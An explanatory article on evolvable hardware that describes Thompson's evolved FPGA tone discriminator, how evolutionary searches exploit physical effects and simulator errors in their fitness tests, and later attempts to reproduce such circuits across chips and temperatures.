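# Evolved hardware and engineering designs that exploit physical and solver loopholes

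## What does it mean for a design to exploit its test?

Evolvable hardware is a branch of engineering in which a computer program works out a circuit's layout by trial and error. Engineers use related methods to design antennas, lenses and load-bearing structures. The program proposes designs, a test scores each one, and the program bases new proposals on those that score well. Since the 1990s, researchers have reported designs that scored very well in ways nobody had planned. Some circuits worked only on one chip, or only in the room where they had evolved. Some structures performed very well in simulation but not in reality. Researchers often describe such a design as exploiting its test.

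### Vary, test, select

Most of the well-known cases come from evolutionary algorithms, search methods that repeatedly vary a population of candidate designs and keep those that score best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) explains that the method borrows replication, variation and selection from biology and applies them to data. The program copies a string of data, changes a few of its elements at random, and lets the better strings have more offspring. Selection depends only on each candidate's score, which a formula called the fitness function calculates from its test results.

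A toy example shows how little the procedure needs to know. Four resistors of 10, 20, 40 and 80 ohms sit in a row on a board, and each has a switch that can bypass it. Four bits describe the switches: a 1 puts the resistor into the circuit, a 0 bypasses it. The engineer wants a total of 130 ohms, so the fitness function is

fitness = −|R − 130|

where R is the resistance that a meter reads. A perfect board scores 0 and every other board scores less. Say the search starts at 0110, which gives 60 ohms and a score of −70. A random flip of the last bit gives 0111, or 140 ohms, and the score rises to −10, so the program keeps the change. Flipping the first bit as well would give 150 ohms and −20, so the program discards that. Flipping the second bit gives 0011, or 120 ohms. The score is still −10, and this program keeps ties. From there a flip of the first bit gives 1011, exactly 130 ohms, and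 the search is over. Real algorithms handle dozens or hundreds of strings at once and usually splice pieces of two parents together, but the logic is the same.

Now suppose the first switch on this board is worn and adds 10 ohms whenever it is in the bypass position. The string 0011 then measures 130 ohms and gets a perfect score. On any other board it would measure 120. The search reaches 0011 one flip before it would have reached 1011, so it stops there.

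The program flips bits and compares numbers without any knowledge of resistors, worn switches or the engineer's intentions, so "exploit" here does not imply cunning. Lehman and colleagues likewise point out that evolution lacks foresight and intention, and add that a loophole in the measure is often easier to reach than the result the experimenter wanted. Their evidence is a collection of first-hand anecdotes, which they chose from 90 submissions because they were surprising. The anecdotes show that such results occur in many laboratories and many kinds of problem, but they can't show how often.

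### Digital chips made of amplifiers

The best-known evolved circuits were developed on a field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, a chip on which a string of configuration bits sets the logic cells and the wiring between them. *ARIANNA* (2025), a paper on customizing such chips, describes the modern layout as a grid of repeated tiles, most of them blocks of configurable logic, surrounded by wiring. Each configuration bit sets a small detail, such as the position of a routing switch or one entry in the table that determines a cell's output. An ordinary processor runs a list of instructions on fixed circuitry, whereas loading a new string into an FPGA produces a circuit that "exists physically on the chip", according to *Geometry- and Topology-Informed Quantum Computing* (2026).

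This makes the FPGA convenient for evolution, because the design is already a string of bits that a program can copy and mutate. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) used 96 logic blocks of a cheap modern FPGA. Each block takes 864 bits, for a total of 82,944, far too many to search in reasonable time. So they let the algorithm change only which neighbours feed a block, how the block takes in those signals, and which logical operation it performs. The search in *Real Time Evolvable Hardware for Optimal Reconfiguration of Cusp-Like Pulse Shapers* (2024) is much more restricted. Its algorithm works with 125 strings of 40 bits, and each string only sets four numbers in a pulse-shaping circuit whose structure people had already designed. That leaves far less room for surprises than a search over the wiring itself.

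A digital chip gives an evolved design more to exploit than the word "digital" suggests. Engineers treat an FPGA cell as a device that handles ones and zeros, but physically it works with voltages. A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies. As the input voltage of a simple gate rises slowly from low to high, the output hardly changes for most of the rise. In a narrow band in the middle, however, a small change in the input produces a much larger change in the output, which swings from one extreme to the other. The ratio of output change to input change is called the gain. UBC's *EECE481 Lecture 7*, a set of university slides on circuit design, requires a valid gate to have a region where the gain is above 1 between two regions where it is below 1. High gain is useful because it turns a slightly weak "1" at the input into a full-strength level at the output, which is why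 MIT OpenCourseWare's *Microelectronic Devices and Circuits* (2005) calls high voltage gain the key to regenerating a signal.

Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1996) explain in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* that an engineer who treats transistors as ON/OFF switches can ignore the steep middle region between those states only if behaviour there is kept from influencing the result. Engineers usually do this with a clock, a regular signal that makes each part of the circuit wait until the others have settled.

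An evolutionary algorithm that sets a chip's raw configuration bits, with no clock, doesn't have to follow the rules of digital design. It can join cells into loops whose voltages never settle, and the chip then behaves as a network of amplifiers. The chip's behaviour may depend on parasitic effects, which are unintended electrical properties, such as stray capacitance, that the designer's model leaves out. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) reports an FPGA circuit that evolved to tell two tones apart. Thompson remarks that evolution does not "know" the chip's makers meant the transistors for logic. Evolution uses whatever behaviour the transistors have.

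### Testing on a chip or in a simulation

Thompson's circuit came from intrinsic evolution, in which the experimenter builds and measures every candidate on real hardware. In extrinsic evolution, a simulation scores the candidates and the experimenter builds nothing until the end. Thompson and colleagues credit the term "intrinsic" to Hugo de Garis.

In Whitley and colleagues' intrinsic set-up, a desktop computer generates a population of configurations and loads them into the FPGA one at a time. While each circuit runs, a microcontroller samples its output voltage and sends the readings back to the computer, which calculates the fitness and breeds the next generation. Loading a configuration takes about 3.5 seconds. One of their runs had 50 circuits and 100 generations, so loading every circuit once per generation would take nearly five hours, not including the time for measurements.

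Extrinsic evolution replaces the chip and the instruments with a solver, a program that computes a design's behaviour from approximate physical equations. This is far faster for many problems, but Thompson and colleagues warn that simulating a circuit's physics in detail often takes too much computing to be practical. According to Whitley and colleagues, industry also prefers simulation because a manufacturer wants a design that works on every device, not just the one in the laboratory. The drawback is the reality gap, the difference between a design's behaviour in simulation and its behaviour once built.

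Whether a design is tested on real hardware or in simulation also determines what it can exploit. On real hardware there is no model to be wrong, but the circuit can use anything in the room that affects it. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, conclude from their own experiments that unconstrained evolution on hardware will potentially use "any physical characteristic that can influence circuit behaviour". A simulated circuit can use only what is in the equations and the code, including any mistakes in them. It can't pick up interference from a nearby computer unless somebody has programmed that interference.

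### The job, the test and the conditions of use

Designers use "what the design has to do" to mean three things: the job they want done, the test that stands for the job during the search, and the operating conditions, which are the range of devices, temperatures, voltages, loads and surroundings in which the product must work. Treating these as one usually does little harm when the designer is human, because an engineer who knows the purpose fills in whatever the specification omits. An evolutionary algorithm can't do this because it has only the test.

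A test can fail to capture everything a design must do even when its physics is correct. Lehman and colleagues recount how Gagné and colleagues evolved a system of lenses that performed twice as well as the designs an earlier study had identified as probably the best possible. The system met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Nobody had specified a maximum thickness because any optical engineer would know to avoid such a lens. Adding a limit to the fitness function would fix the omission.

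Even a fitness function that described the job perfectly would not ensure that the test covered the conditions of use. Each test runs on a particular chip, with a particular power supply and at a particular temperature, and it has to be short because the algorithm repeats it thousands of times. In the toy example, the engineer wanted 130 ohms from any board, but the test measured only one board, which had one worn switch. The formula was fine, but the engineer could not tell from the score that the board was unrepresentative.

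### Physical loopholes and solver loopholes

A loophole here is a way for a design to score well on its test that does not work in its intended use. Loopholes differ in whether the design actually achieves, during the test, the performance its score indicates.

A physical loophole relies on real effects that are present during testing but absent or different in use. Bird and Layzell report circuits that scored well as oscillators, which generate their own signal, because they were picking up and amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. A solver loophole relies on an error in the simulation. Lehman and colleagues describe how Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The best candidates produced forces so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory, and the simulator sometimes recorded a force of zero, which counted as a perfectly gentle landing.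 Similarly, some structural optimization programs produce checkerboard patterns because the calculation overrates their stiffness.

The resistor board can illustrate both. Suppose the engineer had scored the strings with a program instead of a meter, and had entered the 40-ohm resistor as 50 ohms.

| String | Any sound board | Board with the worn switch | Program with the typing error |
|---|---|---|---|
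| 1011 | 130 ohms | 130 ohms | 140 ohms |
| 0011 | 120 ohms | 130 ohms | 130 ohms |

The string 0011 gets a perfect score from both the worn board and the faulty program. On the worn board, anyone with a meter can confirm the 130 ohms. The program's figure of 130 ohms is an error, which building and measuring a single sound board would expose. Building a single copy is much weaker evidence against a physical loophole, because the copy may share whatever the design depends on. To check for a physical loophole, the engineer has to change the board, the room or the temperature and measure again.

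Whether a physical effect counts as a loophole also depends on where the design will be used. Thompson deliberately let his circuits use the physics of the silicon freely, hoping for designs that needed fewer parts than an engineer's would. A circuit that used stray capacitance to keep time would be unusual but sound if every chip of that type had the same stray capacitance at every temperature it would meet. Feldt's landings would not work under any operating conditions, because the gentle stop never happened.

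Some cases are borderline because the circuit's behaviour is real but the measurement misrepresents it. Whitley and colleagues wanted an oscillator with a set frequency. Their microcontroller counted a pulse each time the output voltage rose through 2 volts, and the fitness function compared the count over one second with the target. The best circuit of the final generation reached the maximum score. An oscilloscope then showed a steady high voltage that dipped at irregular intervals, and in later samples the measured frequency differed from the target by up to 100 hertz. The microcontroller had counted real pulses correctly, but a one-second count does not show whether the pulses are evenly spaced, which is most of what people want from an oscillator. Whitley and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that a one-second test was too short to enforce a steady rhythm.

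Thompson had a similar problem while setting up the tone experiment. The instrument that added up the output voltage responded slightly differently to the two tones, so a circuit that just copied its input to its output could earn a little fitness. Every small change to these useless circuits lowered their score, so the search got stuck on them. Thompson adjusted the fitness formula with two measured constants so that copying the input scored zero.

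## How did an evolved chip tell two tones apart?

Thompson's tone discriminator, for which he needed those two constants, is probably the best-known evolved circuit. He evolved it over two to three weeks at the University of Sussex and described it in 1996. He wanted to see what a search would produce if it could use everything a chip's transistors do, without the restrictions that make digital design manageable. In 1999 he and his colleague Paul Layzell published a detailed analysis of the circuit, but they still could not explain one part of it.

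### One hundred cells and no clock

The chip was a pre-release version of the Xilinx XC6216, an FPGA with 4,096 cells in a 64 × 64 grid. Each cell contains a function unit that turns two or three signals from the four neighbouring cells into one output. The unit can act as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, or as a multiplexer, which uses one signal to choose between two others. The cell sends each neighbour either this output or a signal that has arrived from another side, so it can act as a gate and as wiring at the same time.

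This chip suited evolution because no string of bits could damage it. Its internal connections run in only one direction, and no configuration can join two outputs together, so Thompson could load random strings without checking them first. According to Whitley and colleagues, Xilinx also documented what each configuration bit controlled, which FPGA makers later stopped doing for cost and security reasons.

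Thompson let the algorithm configure only a 10 × 10 corner of the grid. Each cell took 18 bits, so a complete design was a string of 1,800 bits. All the other cells produced constant values. The circuit had one input and one output, and Thompson fixed their positions in advance.

The chip was supposed to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by holding its output at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 volts for the other. A square wave alternates between a low and a high voltage. Each high stretch, or pulse, lasts 500 microseconds at 1 kHz and 50 microseconds at 10 kHz. (The actual frequencies were 1.042 and 10.416 kHz, which were easier to generate.)

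Thompson gave the circuit no clock, which would have made the task easy by letting it count the ticks in each pulse. He also gave it no resistor and capacitor, which would have worked because the capacitor would charge further during the longer pulse. A cell on this chip passes a signal on in less than 5 nanoseconds, and the longer pulse lasts 100,000 times as long as that. *Evolving A Conscious Machine* (Taubes, 1998), a magazine article based on interviews with Thompson, compares the problem to telling a year from a decade with only the second hand of a watch and without counting.

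In principle, the search could have built its own clock from cells that pass a signal around a ring. Davidson (1997), in the magazine article *Creatures from primordial silicon*, reports that Thompson thought this unlikely because such a clock would need far more than 100 cells. Many people expected the experiment to fail.

### Partial credit for bad circuits

The search began with 50 random strings. For each one, the equipment first reset the chip to clear anything left over from the previous circuit, then loaded the string and played ten half-second bursts of sound. Five bursts were at 1 kHz and five at 10 kHz, in a random order that changed every time, with no gaps between them. An analogue integrator, an instrument that adds up a voltage over time, started from zero at the beginning of each burst and gave a reading at the end. The computer then calculated

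fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

with k₁ = 1/30730.746 and k₂ = 1/30527.973.

The constants differ by about 0.7%, the size of the integrator's bias towards the 1 kHz tone when a circuit just copies its input.

Apart from this correction, the score is proportional to the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. A circuit that stays at 5 volts for the 1 kHz tone and copies the 10 kHz tone gets about half the maximum score, because a square wave is high half the time and so averages about 2.5 volts. A full score requires averages of 5 and 0 volts. Since the output can't go beyond those limits, the circuit must hold its voltage steady throughout each burst to reach them. Thompson could therefore enforce a steady output by averaging the voltage, whereas Whitley and colleagues could not enforce a regular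 rhythm by counting pulses.

The averages also rewarded tiny improvements. In earlier attempts, Thompson had only checked whether the output was above or below the voltage that counts as a logical 1, and those runs failed. Nearly all random circuits are useless at this task, so the score has to reflect small differences in how badly they perform.

After scoring all 50 strings, the algorithm copied the best one unchanged into the next generation. It filled the other 49 places with offspring, choosing parents by rank so that the top string averaged twice as many offspring as the middle one. In 70% of cases it spliced two parents together at a random point. It then flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each offspring. Each circuit took five seconds to test, so a generation took a little over four minutes, and 5,000 generations took about two weeks.

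### From a constant voltage to a clean answer

Thompson kept an oscilloscope on the output pin and photographed the behaviour of the best circuit at various stages.

| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | constant 5 volts | constant 5 volts |
| 220 | copy of the input, with a fast ripple | copy of the input, with a fast ripple |
| 650 | high, with occasional low pulses | roughly a copy of the input |
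| 1,100 | almost perfectly steady at 5 volts | not yet steady |
| 1,400 | mostly high, irregular | mostly low, irregular |
| 2,800 | steady at 0 volts | 5 volts, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | steady at 0 volts | 5 volts, with rare spikes |
| 4,100 | steady at 0 volts | steady at 5 volts |

The best of the first 50 circuits showed no ability to tell the tones apart, and scored slightly above zero only because the measurements were noisy. At generation 220, the output had a ripple faster than the chip can switch between 0 and 1, so the voltage only wavered a little below its normal high level. This ripple was the first visible sign that the cells were not working as logic gates.

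Around generation 1,400, the best circuits lost the neat response to the 1 kHz tone that earlier ones had developed. They could still score higher because the formula rewards only the gap between the average voltages for the two tones. An untidy circuit that averages 4 volts for one tone and 1 volt for the other scores higher than a tidy one that averages 5 and 2.5. By generation 2,800, the two outputs had also swapped, with 0 volts now indicating the lower tone. The vertical bars in the formula mean that the score is the same whichever tone gets the high voltage. Thompson allowed both options because a search is more likely to succeed when there are more solutions to find.

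Two random strings of 1,800 bits differ in about 900 places, but the strings in this run became very similar before the scores began to rise. This goes against the conventional view of how genetic algorithms work. Most of the progress therefore came from a population of closely related circuits, not from combining very different random ones.

The last spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100, and another thousand generations brought no visible change. Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one. Its output switched between 0 and 5 volts when the tone changed, with no delay visible on the oscilloscope.

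Thompson also tested the circuit on frequencies not used during its evolution. He reports that its output stayed at 5 volts above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts below 1.6 kHz. Between those limits it switched rapidly between the two voltages, spending more time at 0 volts as the frequency fell. The circuit could therefore distinguish frequencies other than the two it was evolved on, although the limits moved when the chip became warmer or cooler.

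### Thirty-two cells, some of them unconnected

To find out which parts of the circuit mattered, Thompson first traced every path through its wires and function units that could lead to the output. Only about half of the cells and wires lay on such a path.

He then had a program test the cells by clamping them, which means fixing a cell's function output at a constant 0 or 1. The program repeatedly picked a cell at random, clamped it and measured the fitness again, releasing the cell only if fitness fell. These tests were longer than the ones during evolution so that they could detect small losses. The program still missed the influence of some cells in the top-left corner, because clamping any one of them had too small an effect to measure, although clamping all of them had a noticeable effect. Thompson clamped these cells by hand and watched the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time,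 looking for rare spikes.

In the end, 32 cells were left. Taubes reports Thompson's estimate that a human designer would have needed 10 to 100 times as many, or a clock. Thompson is more careful in the paper, where he writes that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers". He also suggests that the working core might be so small because algorithms like this one tend to drift towards designs that most mutations don't harm, and a circuit that depends on fewer cells has fewer bits where a mutation can do damage.

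Surprisingly, some of the cells that Thompson could not clamp without harming the circuit had no connection to the output. He shaded these cells grey in the circuit diagram. Clamping a grey cell in the top-left corner did only slight harm, either adding unwanted pulses to the output or making it respond a little more slowly when the tone changed. But clamping the function unit of one grey cell at the bottom right severely degraded the circuit, even though no neighbouring cell used that unit's result. Two working connections did pass through this cell to other parts of the circuit.

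So the grey cells had to be affecting the others by some route besides the normal wiring. Thompson suggested the cells' shared power-supply lines, or electromagnetic coupling between neighbours. Taubes adds a third candidate from the interviews, the silicon layer under the circuit.

### How to analyse a circuit that nobody designed

Engineers usually understand a circuit by dividing it into parts and working out what each part does. This works because human designers build circuits that way, but nothing in Thompson's experiment favoured separate parts with separate jobs. Thompson's first idea, according to Davidson, was that the many feedback loops produced delayed copies of the input, which interfered with the original. Thompson added that he didn't "have the faintest idea how it works".

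In their 1999 analysis, Thompson and Layzell therefore asked narrower questions, mainly whether an engineer could trust the circuit to keep working. Even a simple system with feedback can behave well for a long time and then suddenly change, which the five-second fitness test would not have revealed.

Watching the input and output in normal use helps little with such questions, because a good circuit's output mostly reflects the task it evolved to do. The analyst has to look inside the circuit or create abnormal conditions, for example by feeding in unusual signals, changing the temperature or supply voltage, or replacing a cell with one that does nothing. Other evidence comes from the chip's power use and radio emissions, and from attempts to reproduce its behaviour in a simulation or with other components. An evolved circuit also has ancestors and close relatives, whose simpler behaviour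 may show how the circuit's method began. Some of these methods disturb what they measure. For example, bringing an internal signal out to a pin requires extra wiring on the chip, which sometimes changed the circuit's behaviour or stopped it from working.

Thompson and Layzell began by treating every cell as an ordinary logic gate, although they knew this was at best partly true. This let them draw the circuit as a logic diagram, which they divided into parts A, B and C. The diagram contained several feedback loops and many gates in which one input can override the other. For instance, an AND gate with one input at 0 outputs 0 whatever its other input is. If such a gate is part of a loop, a 0 on its input from outside the loop stops the feedback.

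A high input to the circuit fixes the output of some gates in parts A and B. These fix the next ones, and within 20 nanoseconds every loop in the two parts is cut and every gate has settled. Part C is built around a multiplexer. Once part B has settled, the multiplexer feeds part C's output back to it after about 9 nanoseconds, without inverting it. Such a loop tends to hold whatever value it has, and the circuit's final output comes from this loop.

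### No activity during the pulse

Thompson and Layzell had already noticed that the output changed only when the input fell from high to low. They then tried single pulses instead of continuous tones, and the circuit responded correctly to these too. One short pulse switched the output to 5 volts, and further short pulses left it there. One long pulse switched it back to 0. The length of the low stretches made no difference as long as they lasted at least 200 nanoseconds. The circuit told the tones apart by measuring the width of each high pulse.

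This fits the earlier frequency measurements. A high pulse lasts about 110 microseconds at 4.5 kHz and about 310 microseconds at 1.6 kHz. The circuit therefore treated pulses under about 110 microseconds as short and pulses over about 310 as long, with no sharp cutoff in between.

The circuit gave the correct output within 200 nanoseconds of the end of a pulse, which lasted either 50 or 500 microseconds. According to the logic diagram, no gate changed state after the first 20 nanoseconds until the pulse ended, so something must have recorded the pulse's length without any gate switching.

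Thompson and Layzell found it hard to believe that the circuit was inactive during the pulse, so they looked for hidden activity. The chip's power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse, whereas switching gates would have drawn more. They also routed internal signals to a pin one at a time. In every feedback loop, they could observe at least one signal while the circuit still worked correctly, and none of these signals showed any activity during the pulse. Very short spikes, or glitches, might still have been circulating too fast to show up at a pin, so they hand-designed a detector, using two of the chip's own cells, that would flip if a glitch passed. It never flipped during a pulse in any of the loops. Each check could have missed a different kind of activity, but all three agreed with the logic diagram.

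Thompson and Layzell also tried to reproduce the circuit outside the FPGA. They first simulated it in PSPICE, a standard circuit simulator, with a wide range of delays and parasitic capacitances. The simulated circuit settled within a few tens of nanoseconds, as the real one did, but it never distinguished long pulses from short ones. They then built the circuit from separate multiplexer chips, copying the way the FPGA forms its gates and the relative delays between them, but this version also failed. The logic diagram and realistic delays were therefore not enough to reproduce the mechanism that recorded the pulse length.

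Thompson and Layzell found further evidence in the circuit's ancestors. The first ancestor to respond to frequency kept its output low during a pulse, then oscillated at one of two frequencies depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower frequency, yet the two had identical logic diagrams. The mutations between them included changes such as switching the source of an input that a cell did not use. Such a change has no effect on the circuit's logic, but it does alter the chip's physical state.

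The final circuit still contained a version of the ancestor's trick. Put together, the findings give this sequence:

1. The input goes high. Within 20 nanoseconds parts A and B stop, and part C holds the previous answer.
2. For 50 or 500 microseconds no gate switches, but some physical property of the chip changes slowly.
3. The input goes low and releases the loops in part A. They begin to oscillate in one of two ways, depending on the state that the pulse has left behind.
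4. Parts B and C turn the difference in the first 100 nanoseconds of this oscillation into a high or low output.
5. Part C holds that output steady while the rest of the circuit goes on oscillating, until the next pulse.

Steps 4 and 5 are well understood, and Thompson and Layzell reproduced them in simulation. Both steps depend on precise delays in the connections from part A to parts B and C. The grey cells fine-tune the timing of a few sensitive signals. All of them lie right next to these connections or have them running through, and varying the delays in the simulation had effects similar to interfering with the grey cells on the chip. This evidence doesn't establish how a neighbouring cell physically alters a delay.

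Every high pulse returns the whole circuit to the same fixed logical state, so irregularities have little chance to build up from one cycle to the next. Thompson and Layzell therefore concluded that the circuit was very unlikely to break down suddenly after a long period of normal operation. Their argument covers only the circuit's own dynamics, not the effects of changing the chip or temperature.

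### What recorded the length of the pulse?

Nobody has explained step 2. Thompson and Layzell ruled out circulating glitches and every other kind of circuit activity, including beat frequencies, the slow rhythms that arise when two fast oscillations of slightly different frequency combine. They also ruled out metastability, in which a digital element hovers between 0 and 1 for an unpredictable time before it settles, and self-heating, in which the chip's own warming or cooling would have served as a timer.

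Their remaining guess was a parasitic capacitance that slowly charges or discharges during the pulse. A capacitance stores charge, and a voltage on it that drains away through a resistance falls according to

V(t) = V₀ × e^(−t/τ)

where V₀ is the starting voltage and the time constant τ measures how slowly the charge drains. Suppose, purely for illustration, that τ were 200 microseconds. After a short pulse 78% of the voltage would remain, and after a long one only 8%. No gate would have to switch in the meantime. When the input fell, the leftover voltage could tip part A into one oscillation or the other, and the high gain of the cells would amplify even a very small difference.

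This would act as the resistor and capacitor that Thompson had left out of the experiment, though no circuit diagram of the chip shows it. He and Layzell presented the idea as a guess and never located such a capacitance. Their simulations had included parasitic capacitances without success, so an ordinary stray capacitance in an obvious place is probably not enough. Whitley and colleagues report that Xilinx discontinued this family of chips soon afterwards, and that experiments of this type stopped until a different FPGA made them possible again.

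### The popular version

The story is usually told more dramatically. *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007), a popular web article from Damn Interesting, says the chip used 37 of its 100 cells. According to the article, five of these had no connection to the rest, yet disabling any one of the five left the circuit unable to tell the tones apart. It gives magnetic flux as the most likely cause.

Thompson's measurements do not support the claim about the five cells. Disabling most of the grey cells caused occasional errors or a short delay. Only disabling the one at the bottom right caused severe failure. The exaggeration predates the web article. Davidson wrote in 1997 that the circuit stopped working when Thompson disconnected the five cells, though without claiming that each was essential.

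The figure of 37 seems to come from adding Davidson's "further five" cells to the 32 essential ones. Taubes includes the unconnected cells in the 32 and reports that Thompson could hold the other 68 constant. Taubes's count fits Thompson's procedure better, because the 32 are the cells left after he clamped every cell he could, and he could not clamp the grey cells without doing harm.

Lehman and colleagues describe the discovery slightly differently from Thompson. In their account, he disabled all the elements outside the main circuit because he assumed they had no effect. Thompson did leave out unconnected cells when he traced the paths on paper, but the program that did the clamping did not rely on that assumption. It clamped cells at random and kept each clamp only if the score did not drop.

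The magnetic flux explanation goes back to Thompson, who early on mentioned electromagnetic coupling as one of several possibilities. Taubes reported it in 1998 as the most likely one, but no experiment confirmed it. According to the 1999 analysis, the grey cells adjust delays on the paths out of part A, while the memory of the pulse length is already present in part A's starting state, before any signal travels along those paths. The popular version does not distinguish between the two.

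## Do evolved circuits work on another chip or at another temperature?

Thompson and Layzell's reasons for trusting the tone discriminator applied to one chip at a steady temperature. A manufacturer would need the circuit to work on every chip of the same model and at any ordinary room temperature. Thompson had already run some simple tests of both.

### A light bulb and an open window

During evolution, the temperature of the chip's case stayed within 5 °C of 31.2 °C. Thompson heated the finished circuit beyond that range by putting a 60-watt light bulb near the chip, and cooled it by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening.

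| Case temperature | Output for 10 kHz | Output for 1 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 43.0 °C | 5 volts, with brief drops to 0 | steady at 0 volts |
| 31.2 °C | steady at 5 volts | steady at 0 volts |
| 23.5 °C | steady at 5 volts | 0 volts, with brief jumps to 5 |

The circuit worked perfectly over the 10 °C range in which it had evolved, and Thompson thought nobody could reasonably expect more. But the range was narrow, and the circuit made errors at 23.5 °C, less than 3 °C below its lower end.

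Outside that temperature range, the circuit still told high tones from low ones, but the frequencies separating them had changed. Heating the circuit to 43.0 °C raised the frequency above which the output stayed at 5 volts from 4.5 kHz to more than 10.4 kHz, the higher of the two test tones. Cooling it lowered the frequency below which the output stayed at 0 volts from 1.6 kHz to less than 1.04 kHz, the lower test tone.

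Some drift with temperature was inevitable, because a circuit that measures how long a pulse lasts has to compare it with something, and Thompson's circuit had only its own components, whose resistance, capacitance and delays all change with temperature. Most digital devices use a quartz clock, which keeps nearly the same time when it warms up. These devices usually behave normally until they get close to their thermal limit and then fail abruptly.

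The size of the shift is also a clue to how the circuit worked. A logic gate's delay typically changes by only a few percent over 12 °C, but the limit more than doubled. Leakage currents in silicon roughly double with every 10 °C rise, so the shift fits Thompson and Layzell's guess that a stray capacitance slowly loses its charge during the pulse, though it doesn't show where such a capacitance might be.

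### Another corner of the chip

The cells of an FPGA are supposed to be identical, but manufacturing leaves them with slightly different delays and capacitances. To see how much these differences mattered, Thompson loaded all 50 strings of the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip.

The circuit that had been the best lost about 7% of its score. The score measures the gap between two average voltages, so a 7% loss could mean, for example, that the output was at the wrong voltage 7% of the time for one of the tones. That error rate would be a serious problem in decoding data sent over a telephone line as tones, which Thompson had suggested as a possible use for such a circuit.

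But another circuit in the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new region. Thompson let evolution continue, and it recovered perfect performance after 100 generations, which took about seven hours, compared with two weeks for the original run. He then moved the new population back to the old region. The best circuit again got worse, but another member of the population worked perfectly.

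The 50 strings were closely related, so the circuits probably used the same method and differed in small details. Some of those details happened to suit the other region. This suggests that the method could work elsewhere on the chip and that only its fine adjustment depended on particular cells.

Thompson and Layzell later loaded the circuit onto a second chip of the same model, which had not been used during evolution. The circuit performed worse there too.

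### Why the experiments stopped

Other laboratories soon lost the means to repeat this work, because Xilinx discontinued the chip and FPGA makers began to keep their configuration formats secret for security reasons. According to the electronics magazine Elektor, many large FPGAs load their configuration from an external memory chip every time they power up, so competitors could copy the design and attackers could tamper with it. Large modern FPGAs also support encryption.

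Researchers who don't know the format of a chip's configuration bits can describe a circuit in a standard language and use the manufacturer's software to convert it. According to *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024), this conversion can take hours to days per circuit. Thompson's run involved 250,000 tests, so even at one hour each, the conversions would have taken more than 28 years. The paper also expresses doubt that a software simulation could replace the chip. Its unclocked circuits ran on a modern Xilinx chip and gave slightly different outputs each time they received the same input.

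Some groups partly worked around the secrecy surrounding Xilinx's later Virtex chips by letting evolution change only the logic function of each cell. They kept the wiring fixed because decoding the wiring bits seemed impractical, so evolution could no longer build its own feedback loops, which were essential to the tone discriminator.

Whitley and colleagues note that later accounts blamed the decline on other problems, such as long test times and the difficulty of evolving larger circuits. They think the loss of the chip mattered more. Their explanation has the advantage of also accounting for why work stopped on small circuits, which Thompson had shown were practical to evolve.

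People with no particular interest in evolution made this kind of research possible again. Claire Wolf and Mathias Lasser started Project IceStorm to document the configuration format of the iCE40, a family of cheap, low-power FPGAs made by Lattice. The project made its first public release in March 2015 and by May had a complete set of open-source tools for turning a circuit description into a working chip. Outsiders have decoded other chips too. *Patching FPGAs* (2024), a paper on the security risks of modified configurations, cites similar documentation for Xilinx's 7-series chips and a full break of their encryption.

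### One design on four chips

Whitley and colleagues first checked whether modern chips of the same model still differ. They designed a ring oscillator by hand, joining the logic blocks in the chip's central column into a loop. A signal circulates through the loop at a frequency that depends on the blocks' total delay. They loaded the same configuration into four iCE40 chips and let each warm up in a room at 20 °C.

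The four chips ran at 9.365, 9.503, 9.538 and 9.912 MHz, so the fastest was about 6% faster than the slowest. The design was not evolved, so the differences came from the chips. A conventional designer allows for them by choosing a clock slow enough for the slowest chip. An unclocked circuit has no such allowance, and its behaviour may depend on which of two signals arrives first.

The differences between chips also make evolution slower. Testing a population on several chips at once would save time, but a circuit's score on one chip might not hold on another.

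The first evolutionary run had a deliberately easy goal, which was to make the output voltage vary as much as possible. The fitness function was

fitness = (1/N) × Σ |xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁|

where the x values are successive voltage readings and N, the number of readings, was 500. The scores rose over 100 generations, with long periods of slow improvement and a few sudden leaps. Whitley and colleagues attribute the leaps to the wiring. A group of blocks may already produce a useful signal without being connected to the output, and then a single mutation connects it.

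### An oscillator that worked on one chip

Next came the pulse oscillator, a task that Thompson had also used. He had evolved a circuit with a period of about a millisecond, which corresponds to 1 kHz. Whitley and colleagues took over his fitness function,

fitness = 1 / |f − n|

where f is the target frequency and n is the number of pulses counted in one second. This formula strongly favours the last few steps towards the target. A circuit that misses by four pulses gets a quarter of the score of one that misses by a single pulse, and a circuit that misses by 100 gets a hundredth. In the run they describe, the best score took 70 generations to reach a quarter of the maximum and then jumped to the maximum within about five more.

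The winning circuit's output was high but dipped at irregular intervals. The microcontroller counted one pulse each time the voltage rose after a dip, so a circuit with the right number of dips in a second received the maximum score. Later runs also produced circuits with an inverted waveform.

Luck probably helped as well, because the winner's frequency was so unstable that in other tests it would often have missed the target by dozens of pulses and scored very low. Whitley and colleagues suspect that the steep fitness formula may have contributed to this instability. They also suggest that slow rhythms may be harder to evolve on modern chips, which pack their components more densely.

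They then loaded the winner into three other chips of the same model. Two produced no measurable output. The third oscillated at 30 kHz, give or take 5 kHz, with a stronger signal than the original.

Temperature had an equally large effect on the original chip. When Whitley and colleagues heated it to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude and then the output dropped to 0 volts. The circuit recovered once the chip cooled. At 7 °C it produced nothing for several minutes, then worked as before once the chip had warmed to nearly its normal temperature.

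A change of speed alone can't explain failures this large. In an ordinary ring oscillator, a 6% difference in delays would change the frequency by only about 6%. Small differences between chips more likely pushed the evolved circuit into a different kind of behaviour.

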